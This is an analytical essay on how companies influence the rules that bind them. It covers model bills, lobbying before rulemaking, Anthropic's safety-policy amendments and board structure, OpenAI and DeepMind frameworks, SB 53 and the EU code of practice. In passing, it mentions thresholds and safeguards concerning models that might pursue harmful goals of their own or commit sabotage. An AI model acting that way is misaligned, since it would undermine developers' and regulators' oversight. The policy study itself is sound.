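With one asbestos bill from the 2019 investigation, the supplier of the text had nearly complete influence over what the sponsor proposed but much less over what the legislature did. ALEC's model bill required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. Jerry Sonnenberg, a Colorado senator who introduced it, said that he had not written it and left the explaining to "my experts". One of them was a co-chairman of ALEC's task force on civil justice and a paid consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce's legal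 reform group. Sonnenberg said he had not known that the man worked for the Chamber. At least 32 states considered the bill and 12 enacted it, but Colorado's legislators rejected it twice.

Defenders of model bills include people with no connection to business. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun control group, told the reporters that legislators rarely invent a policy on their own. Some model bills have made it easier for members of the military to vote. About half of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed knew they had used a model bill. An AI developer can supply a text in the same way, as Anthropic did when it shared a draft bill with Congress.

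### Influence before a formal proposal

Many US agencies restrict private conversations about a rule once they have proposed it, or require officials to put a summary on the public record. No similar limits apply while officials are still writing the proposal. Early wording also tends to last, because courts often criticize a final rule that goes well beyond the proposal. Negotiated rulemaking moves these early talks into a committee with a published membership, but agencies rarely use it.

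In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2011) measured the effect of off-the-record contacts at this stage. She studied 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies. For each one, the agency had published an early notice that it was considering a rule. Her team sampled 230 of the 619 comments on those notices, then interviewed 133 of the commenters by telephone and asked whether they had also communicated with officials outside the written comment. Other researchers compared each early notice with the later proposal, or with the agency's announcement that it was dropping the rule. They recorded whether the agency had moved towards more regulation or less, and whether each commenter had wanted that change.

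Of the 126 people who answered the question about private contacts, 49 reported at least one, usually face to face. In Yackee's statistical model, a commenter had a 58% chance of getting the change they wanted without a private contact and an 82% chance with one. People with private contacts were also more likely to have given officials data, studies or wording for the rule.

The gap was wider for rules that the agencies withdrew (43% against 84%) than for rules they completed (64% against 82%). This suggests that private contacts are more useful for stopping a rule than for shaping one. But the agencies withdrew only seven of the rules, and Yackee treats the comparison as only suggestive.

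The main result also has limits. The study measured only the direction of a change, so a company that wanted a rule gone and got a slightly weaker one counted as satisfied. Officials may also meet most readily with people they already agree with. The result held when Yackee controlled for other lobbying tactics and for the commenters' age, education and party, but those controls can't rule out this possibility.

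Businesses accounted for 31% of the people who had private contacts, compared with 39% for federal and state officials, and they rated their own influence lowest of the three groups in the study. Industry has had a larger share of such contacts in other fields. In *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren on a 2011 study of the Environmental Protection Agency's records. According to Warren, industry held a "virtual monopoly" on informal contacts before the agency published proposals on hazardous air pollutants.

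Business groups also influence rules at later stages. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the versions before and after review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Changes were more likely when only business groups had lobbied.

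### Public comments on AI rules

Written comments are the part of this process that outsiders can see. Rossi and Stack (2023) consider it well established that regulated companies and other business interests often dominate the comments that engage with a rule's substance. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests send very long ones that seem designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit. One result is what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has called "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit.

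In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in US policymaking on AI. They searched federal notices for AI terms and kept 40 proceedings, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and led to a government response such as guidance or a report. Some were proposed regulations and others only asked for information. The proceedings had drawn 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed those shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, along with near-identical copies from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read as text. That left 2,664 comments.

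They used a language model to extract every citation or informal reference to a source, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. To compare types of commenter, they used statistical models that held comment length constant and allowed for organizations that commented more than once.

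The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one in a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | Over 3 | No clear difference |
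| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses relied mainly on websites, while trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies are writing informally and leaving the legal argument to their associations.

About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. Once the models allowed for differences between individual organizations, no type of commenter relied on preprints more than another.

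Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference there either. Slightly more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves. Of these, 38 (13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this last pattern only as a lead for further study.

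They find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also conclude that businesses acted as "issue advocates", who narrow the options in front of an official, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. The data do not fully support the second claim, because the study did not record what each commenter was arguing for, and a group can cite many sources that all favour one option.

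Counting citations is also an imperfect way to measure information. A developer that describes its unpublished test results may cite nothing and still tell the regulator something nobody else knows. The websites that businesses cited may include their technical reports. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation, so the study could not test whether the evidence made any difference. The study is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm AI regulators with citations in public, but it has no data on private meetings.

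Tran and colleagues also cite a study by Love (2026) of what agencies do with the comments they receive. *Hearing, Not Heeding* analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, using software to track changes in the binding text separately from the explanatory preamble, where agencies discuss the comments. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies were especially likely to cite comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them. Love suggests that officials cite comments to show they considered them, because they want a record that will stand up in court.

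An earlier study of major rules, the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They changed the text more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, and considerably less often when a commenter wanted a change in substance. If formal comments have this little effect, supplying expertise at that stage seldom decides a rule, and a company that wants to shape one has good reason to start before the comment period.

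### Useful information and capture

People who disagree about the AI industry's role mostly agree that regulators need its knowledge. Chalfant (2026) collected their arguments in *Debatable*. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, wants officials to gather as much information from companies as they can. But he argues that companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author."

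Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group with ties to a pro-industry political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at a distance. He expects rules written that way to be obsolete almost immediately. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says governments often don't know which questions to ask. He thinks rules that ignore what companies know about new capabilities and the reliability of tests would be ineffective at best. He also thinks campaign money and officials leaving for industry jobs have damaged the trust that cooperation requires.

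Hauser and Chilukuri disagree mainly about who should turn the information into a rule. Hauser's position requires officials who can write a technical text themselves once they have the facts. Chilukuri thinks governments will take time to build that expertise and must act before they have it. European officials faced the same choice with the code of practice, whose drafters let AI companies comment on successive versions.

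Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a rule governs use their position to shape it for their own benefit. The fact that a rule matches an industry's wishes is not enough to prove capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued. In the authority model, for example, if the regulator and the developer have the same favourite rule half the time and *E* is 0.6, the developer gets its favourite in 66% of cases. In 36% its advice decides the rule, and in the other 30% a well-informed regulator wanted the same rule anyway. Comparing only the final rules with the developer's requests would not distinguish the two kinds of case.

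It can also be hard to say who has captured whom. Lawrence Baxter, writing about financial regulation, doubts that any one group of firms could capture all the agencies involved, and calls capture a "very unsteady concept" in that field. AI developers also disagree with each other, as they did over SB 53, so a rule that suits one may be a defeat for another.

Checking the information itself would give better evidence. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a 20-day test finds nothing that a 5-day test would miss. An independent evaluator with access to the model can check this by running both tests. If the claim holds up, the regulator that shortened the test has learned something useful. If the developer had seen contrary results and left them out, it misled the regulator, and a rule based on its advice is much more likely to be a case of capture.

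Another test is whether overseers change the text they are given once they become better informed. A regulator that hires its own engineers should keep the parts of a developer's text that were correct and change the parts that served only the developer. Hertel-Fernandez's comparison of states comes close to this test. Legislatures with more time and staff enacted fewer ALEC bills, which suggests that some bills passed elsewhere because legislators had no alternative available. The states also differed in other ways, so the evidence is not conclusive.

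Both tests work better with a record of who supplied which passage and when. Yackee discusses a proposal to make agencies log their private contacts before they propose a rule, or to ban those contacts. Outsiders and courts could then see more of the influence that now goes unrecorded. She worries that companies would speak less freely and that officials would lose information they need to write a workable rule.

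## Can a developer rewrite its own safety framework?

Developers have more formal power over their own safety frameworks than over any other rule that binds them. Insiders propose and approve changes, and no government has to agree. Anthropic's framework is a useful test case because the company has issued nine versions since 2023. Its procedure for changes also includes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are independent of management and own no company stock.

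### Anthropic's amendment clause

Changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, are governed by a single item in the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not have to publish a draft, the Trust's advice or the directors' votes, so outsiders can't tell whether the parties had settled the text before the board met.

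If the chief executive wants a change and the officer doesn't, the officer can probably hold it up, since the clause names both as proposers. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't say who can appoint or dismiss them, so a determined chief executive might replace them with someone more willing.

If both executives want the change and the board doesn't, the board can refuse. It can also require edits before approving it, because the clause doesn't limit the board to a yes or no. The clause gives directors no right to start a change, but a board that can replace the chief executive can usually get a proposal when it wants one. The executives therefore have less of an advantage than the proposer in the setter model, though they still decide when a change comes up and write the first draft.

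The Trust is in the weakest position, because the clause entitles it only to give an opinion. The board can hear its objection and approve the change the same day. The clause also covers changes to itself, so the board could remove the consultation requirement after asking the Trust for its opinion.

### Who chooses the board

The Trust has more power than the clause suggests, because it chooses most of the people who vote. It holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which the company filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. If the Trust objected strongly enough to a change in the policy, it could replace directors who supported the change.

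That is a drastic remedy for a disagreement about one document. Directors must also use their own judgment and, in a public benefit corporation, balance the public interest against stockholders' financial interests. They may disagree with the trustees who chose them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, who proposes the changes.

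The Trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is vacant. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board in early October, before the share offering. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. Stockholders had chosen the other three directors, including the president, Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a change to the policy and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have proposed the change and then cast the deciding vote. With the fourth seat filled, the Trust's directors could have stopped it by 4 votes to 3.

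#### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders directs that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four founders who agree can currently outvote all other stockholders combined. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

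The board approves the Responsible Scaling Policy without asking stockholders, so the founders' share carries no vote on it. The share gives the founders control of a minority of board seats. It may matter more in a dispute about the Trust, because the Trust's power over the policy depends on its power to choose directors.

#### Who can change the Trust's powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes two ways to change the Trust's powers under its original design. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or a large enough majority of stockholders could make one without the trustees' consent. The second route was a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

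An older version of Anthropic's charter required at least 75% of the board to approve any charter amendment that modified the Trust, according to ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so three directors chosen by the Trust could have blocked such an amendment. But the 75% rule did not necessarily protect the Trust's separate agreement, which is not public.

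According to loops, by October 2026 the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust. They could not convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without its consent. But loops presumed that the private agreement still let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

The share offering then added a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries voting rights only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust can credibly threaten to replace directors over a change to the policy only when the founders or the employees would side with it.

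OpenAI's experience shows how much employees can matter even without such votes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The board had the formal right to do so, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's employees might support the Trust in a dispute about safety, but the trustees can't count on it.

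The balance will shift if the founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, and the founders' and employees' special shares lapse when it ends. The Trust's share has no expiry date. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups. This normally makes it slower for stockholders to replace a board.

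### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The most important test of the amendment procedure came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions set capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

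Version 3.0 removed that language. It also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons as its own commitment. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry.

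In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. In risk reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it considers that risk justified. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals for better safeguards. It grades its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a company that paused alone might leave the lead to rivals with weaker safeguards. It would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

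Anthropic also argued that the old thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic had expected clear evidence at each threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous.

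A single company also could not implement some of the safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

#### A reversed default

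The old policy had an exception for competition, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

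Williams and Freund say version 3.0 changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The table compares the two policies in four situations. In version 3.4, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

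| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no rival soon will | Required safeguards, or pause | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Required safeguards, or pause | Match or exceed the rivals' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
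| At least one such rival has weak safeguards, and Anthropic has no clear lead | Required safeguards, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No commitment to delay |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | No specific commitment | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The third row describes the situation that Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for. A single careless rival is enough to create it. Anthropic must match its rivals only if it has strong evidence about all of them, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information. When in doubt, it has no duty to delay. It made clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause, but it has not promised to, so nobody can hold it to doing so.

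#### Changing the rule before it applies

Anthropic changed one threshold shortly before the company might have had to act on it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce a written case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise of a written case.

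Anthropic has made smaller changes to its own framework. In 2024 it reported that it had finished some tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the testing interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger set of protections, it narrowed the security standard for those protections so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and those reasons may well be right. It argued, for instance, that the three-month interval had forced teams to rush, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks in question. It also said openly that it timed version 3.0 to revise the policy before models reached the higher levels. It published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 even though the old threshold did not require one. But no outside regulator had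 to approve the changes, and one with that power could have asked for better evidence before agreeing.

#### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. They consider the collective-action problem real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If the company had kept the commitment and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do, and they value the new reports because they also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

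They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk and justifies a release probably won't attract as much. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They argue that Anthropic could easily have offered more, such as requiring the board's consent before releasing any model above a certain capability.

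thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a harsher case. Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which will make it harder for governments and other developers to trust such commitments. thezvi gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance but doesn't think candour cancels the cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, answered part of this charge in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

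The two sides agree that Anthropic had the power to make the change, but disagree about how much a revisable promise was worth. A company can make such a promise more credible by ensuring that withdrawing it would harm the company. Anthropic drew criticism and lost trust, but nobody outside the company could block the change or penalize Anthropic for it.

The rewrite also moved some commitments to a roadmap that is easier to change. The policy requires board approval for changes to the policy itself, but for the roadmap it requires only that Anthropic share the document with the board, the Trust and staff, and publish a redacted version. Anthropic promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal that the company reached early. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least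 as good as its outside testers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It judged the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing the system with testers' findings from April to September. The comparison makes that judgment easier to assess, but Anthropic still set the goal and decided that it had been met.

### What the Trust gained

Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's commitments but gave the Trust a veto in one case. If a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, such as the argument that their models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then inform the board and the Trust.

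The Trust's veto depends on how someone classifies the decision. Suppose a report concludes that a model poses a high risk, that rivals' models pose the same risk, and that the medical benefits alone justify a release. If the comparison with rivals is a minor part of the argument, the Trust has no vote. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison is minor, and the company's experts draft the report.

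Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gave the Trust more ways to check what Anthropic tells it. The Trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. The reviewers receive a copy of the report with very few redactions, and the organizations that employ them can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a full external review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish comments within 30 days.

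These rights matter because the Trust's members are not mainly AI specialists. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. thezvi sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviews make the Trust more likely to learn the facts for itself, which should reduce the executives' real authority over it. Directors also find it harder to ignore a trustee who can cite an independent reviewer's objection.

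But Anthropic put these rights in the policy, so the board can remove them like anything else in it. The Trust could only give its opinion or use its power to replace directors. Its right to elect directors is more secure because it comes from a special class of stock.

#### Moving a definition

Anthropic can also change how often these safeguards apply by redefining what counts as a highly capable model. An outside review is required when a report covers such a model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Two of the commitments about competitors also depend on the definition. Anthropic revised it in versions 3.1 and 3.4.

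One way for a model to qualify is to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so the year's gain would have to be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools restore it to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth in one, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. The argument is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing much of the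 work of developing AI without triggering the outside review.

The same version cut the number of employees who must receive unredacted risk reports. Anthropic had promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 people. Other cleared staff still receive a lightly redacted report. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, so the minimum is under 4% of them. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

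### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's procedure gives the chief executive a larger role. Under its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a designee decides. The board can reverse the decision, but a change can take effect without its approval. At Anthropic, the board must approve a change first.

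In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing the document at least once a year. The February 2025 version had assigned internal councils to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities. So Google's own staff judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards and whether the framework itself needs to be strengthened.

All three companies take rivals' conduct into account in their frameworks. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned only that its adoption of the framework's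 measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful developer. Suppose four developers keep their safeguards at 8 on the strictness scale, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 4, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. None would need to amend its framework, because the clause already allows the adjustment.

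State officials have some influence over OpenAI's safety decisions. In October 2025, while restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit that controls the business has a safety committee that can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.

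These commitments make it harder for the company to use a weakened framework as permission to release a model, because the committee can be stricter than the framework. But OpenAI's published commitments don't require either attorney general to approve changes to the framework. As at Anthropic, the outside protection consists mainly of rules about who governs the company.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer will revisit and update it, so the law requires an amendment procedure but leaves its design to the company.

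The safety and security chapter of the EU code requires signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also explain in a changelog how and why they changed the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code.

Publishing a change informs everyone, notifying a particular authority informs that authority, and requiring the authority's approval lets it refuse the change. None of the arrangements in the table gives outsiders the right to refuse a change.

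| Source of the duty | Who learns of a change | Deadline | Reasons required | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The public | The day the change takes effect | No, only a record of the differences | None |
| SB 53 | The public | 30 days after a material change | Yes | None |
| EU code | The AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the change | Yes | None |

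The deadlines allow a developer to act before outsiders can respond. SB 53 appears to permit a company to weaken a safeguard on the 1st of the month, release a model under the new rule on the 10th, and publish the change and its reasons on the 30th, when customers may already be using the model. The company must also publish a report on the model at release, which might reveal the change sooner.

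A developer that has to publish its reasons for a change may still drop one that it can't defend, and observers would never see the dropped change. SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An insincere justification could therefore carry a legal risk. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

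California's SB 53 doesn't necessarily apply to a company's best-known safety document. Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its duties under the law through separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, California's Attorney General probably can't enforce it as part of the statutory framework. Anthropic could then withdraw the commitment without having to justify a material change under the law, though it did publish its reasons for version 3.0 of the policy.

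There is a case for keeping ambitious goals separate from legally binding commitments, because a cautious lawyer would advise a company to publish fewer goals if all of them became binding. But with this separation, readers need to know which document contains a promise before they can tell how easily the company can withdraw it.

### Reinterpreting the text

A developer may not need to amend its framework if it can reinterpret the existing text. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and the board and the Trust need not approve them in advance. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

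Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance included a dispute of this kind. The company had replaced some of the placeholder tests its policy named for measuring how well a model could act on its own. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, reported the ambiguity as a possible shortfall and rewrote the ambiguous passage. It also admitted that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, though it considered the resulting risk low.

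OpenAI faced a more serious accusation in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, and that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

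The dispute shows why a duty to follow a framework constrains a developer less when the developer wrote the framework loosely. If OpenAI's reading was correct, it had changed nothing and owed the public no justification, but under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI should have added the safeguards or amended the framework first. Even if a court penalizes a developer for a breach, the developer can rewrite the passage it breached before releasing its next model.

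## Can developers steer the European code they sign?

Developers have less formal power over the EU's code of practice than over their own frameworks, because they can't approve or block its text. They can still influence it through their expertise and their access to the people who draft it, and because the code is only useful if developers sign it.

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk.

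### Who drafts, who approves and what happens otherwise

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. It may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process", so the Act offers providers a more direct role than it offers those groups.

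The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups and write the text, although it could have let the companies write the first draft. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over three rounds of consultation.

The chairs could propose what the code would say, while companies could only be consulted. The AI Office and the AI Board had to find the code adequate. The European Parliament had no formal role, although it had helped write the Act.

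Since an amendment in July 2026, the Commission itself assesses whether the next version of the code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Member states used to share the right to approve the code through the Board, and now have a strong right to be consulted.

If the experts had not finished an adequate code by August 2, 2025, the Commission could have set common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on. The Commission was not required to do this, and without common rules, companies would have had only the Act's general wording to follow.

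How strict a code a developer would accept depended on what it expected to happen without one. Suppose its ideal is 3 on the strictness scale, the Act alone amounts to 4, and the Commission's common rules would be 8. If the developer thinks common rules are 50% likely, it expects to end up 3 points from its ideal, so it would accept a code as strict as 6. If it thinks they are only 25% likely, it expects to end up 2 points away, and its limit falls to 5. The Commission therefore weakens the drafters' position if it seems reluctant to write common rules, even if it never has to decide whether to write them.

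### What changed from draft to draft

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The table follows four provisions from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to the final text.

| Provision | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
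|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | Optional to consider | Not on the fixed list, but signatories must look for systemic risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside testing before release | Developers ensure "sufficient" independent testing | Required, with less room for exemptions than in the second draft | Required unless the developer can justify an exception |
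| Near misses | Report them to the AI Office, like serious incidents | Track, document and report them | Report them if they seem connected to a serious incident |
| Copyright checks on other parties' data sets | "Reasonable" due diligence before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Not among the chapter's main measures |

The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination, and comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The second draft of the code created a lower tier of risks that developers need only consider. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination into that tier, and the third draft did so.

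The final text partly reversed that change. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), signatories must always assess a fixed set of risks, such as cyberattacks. They must also consider broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any that could be systemic. Signatories no longer automatically have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, but they must still consider whether it could be one.

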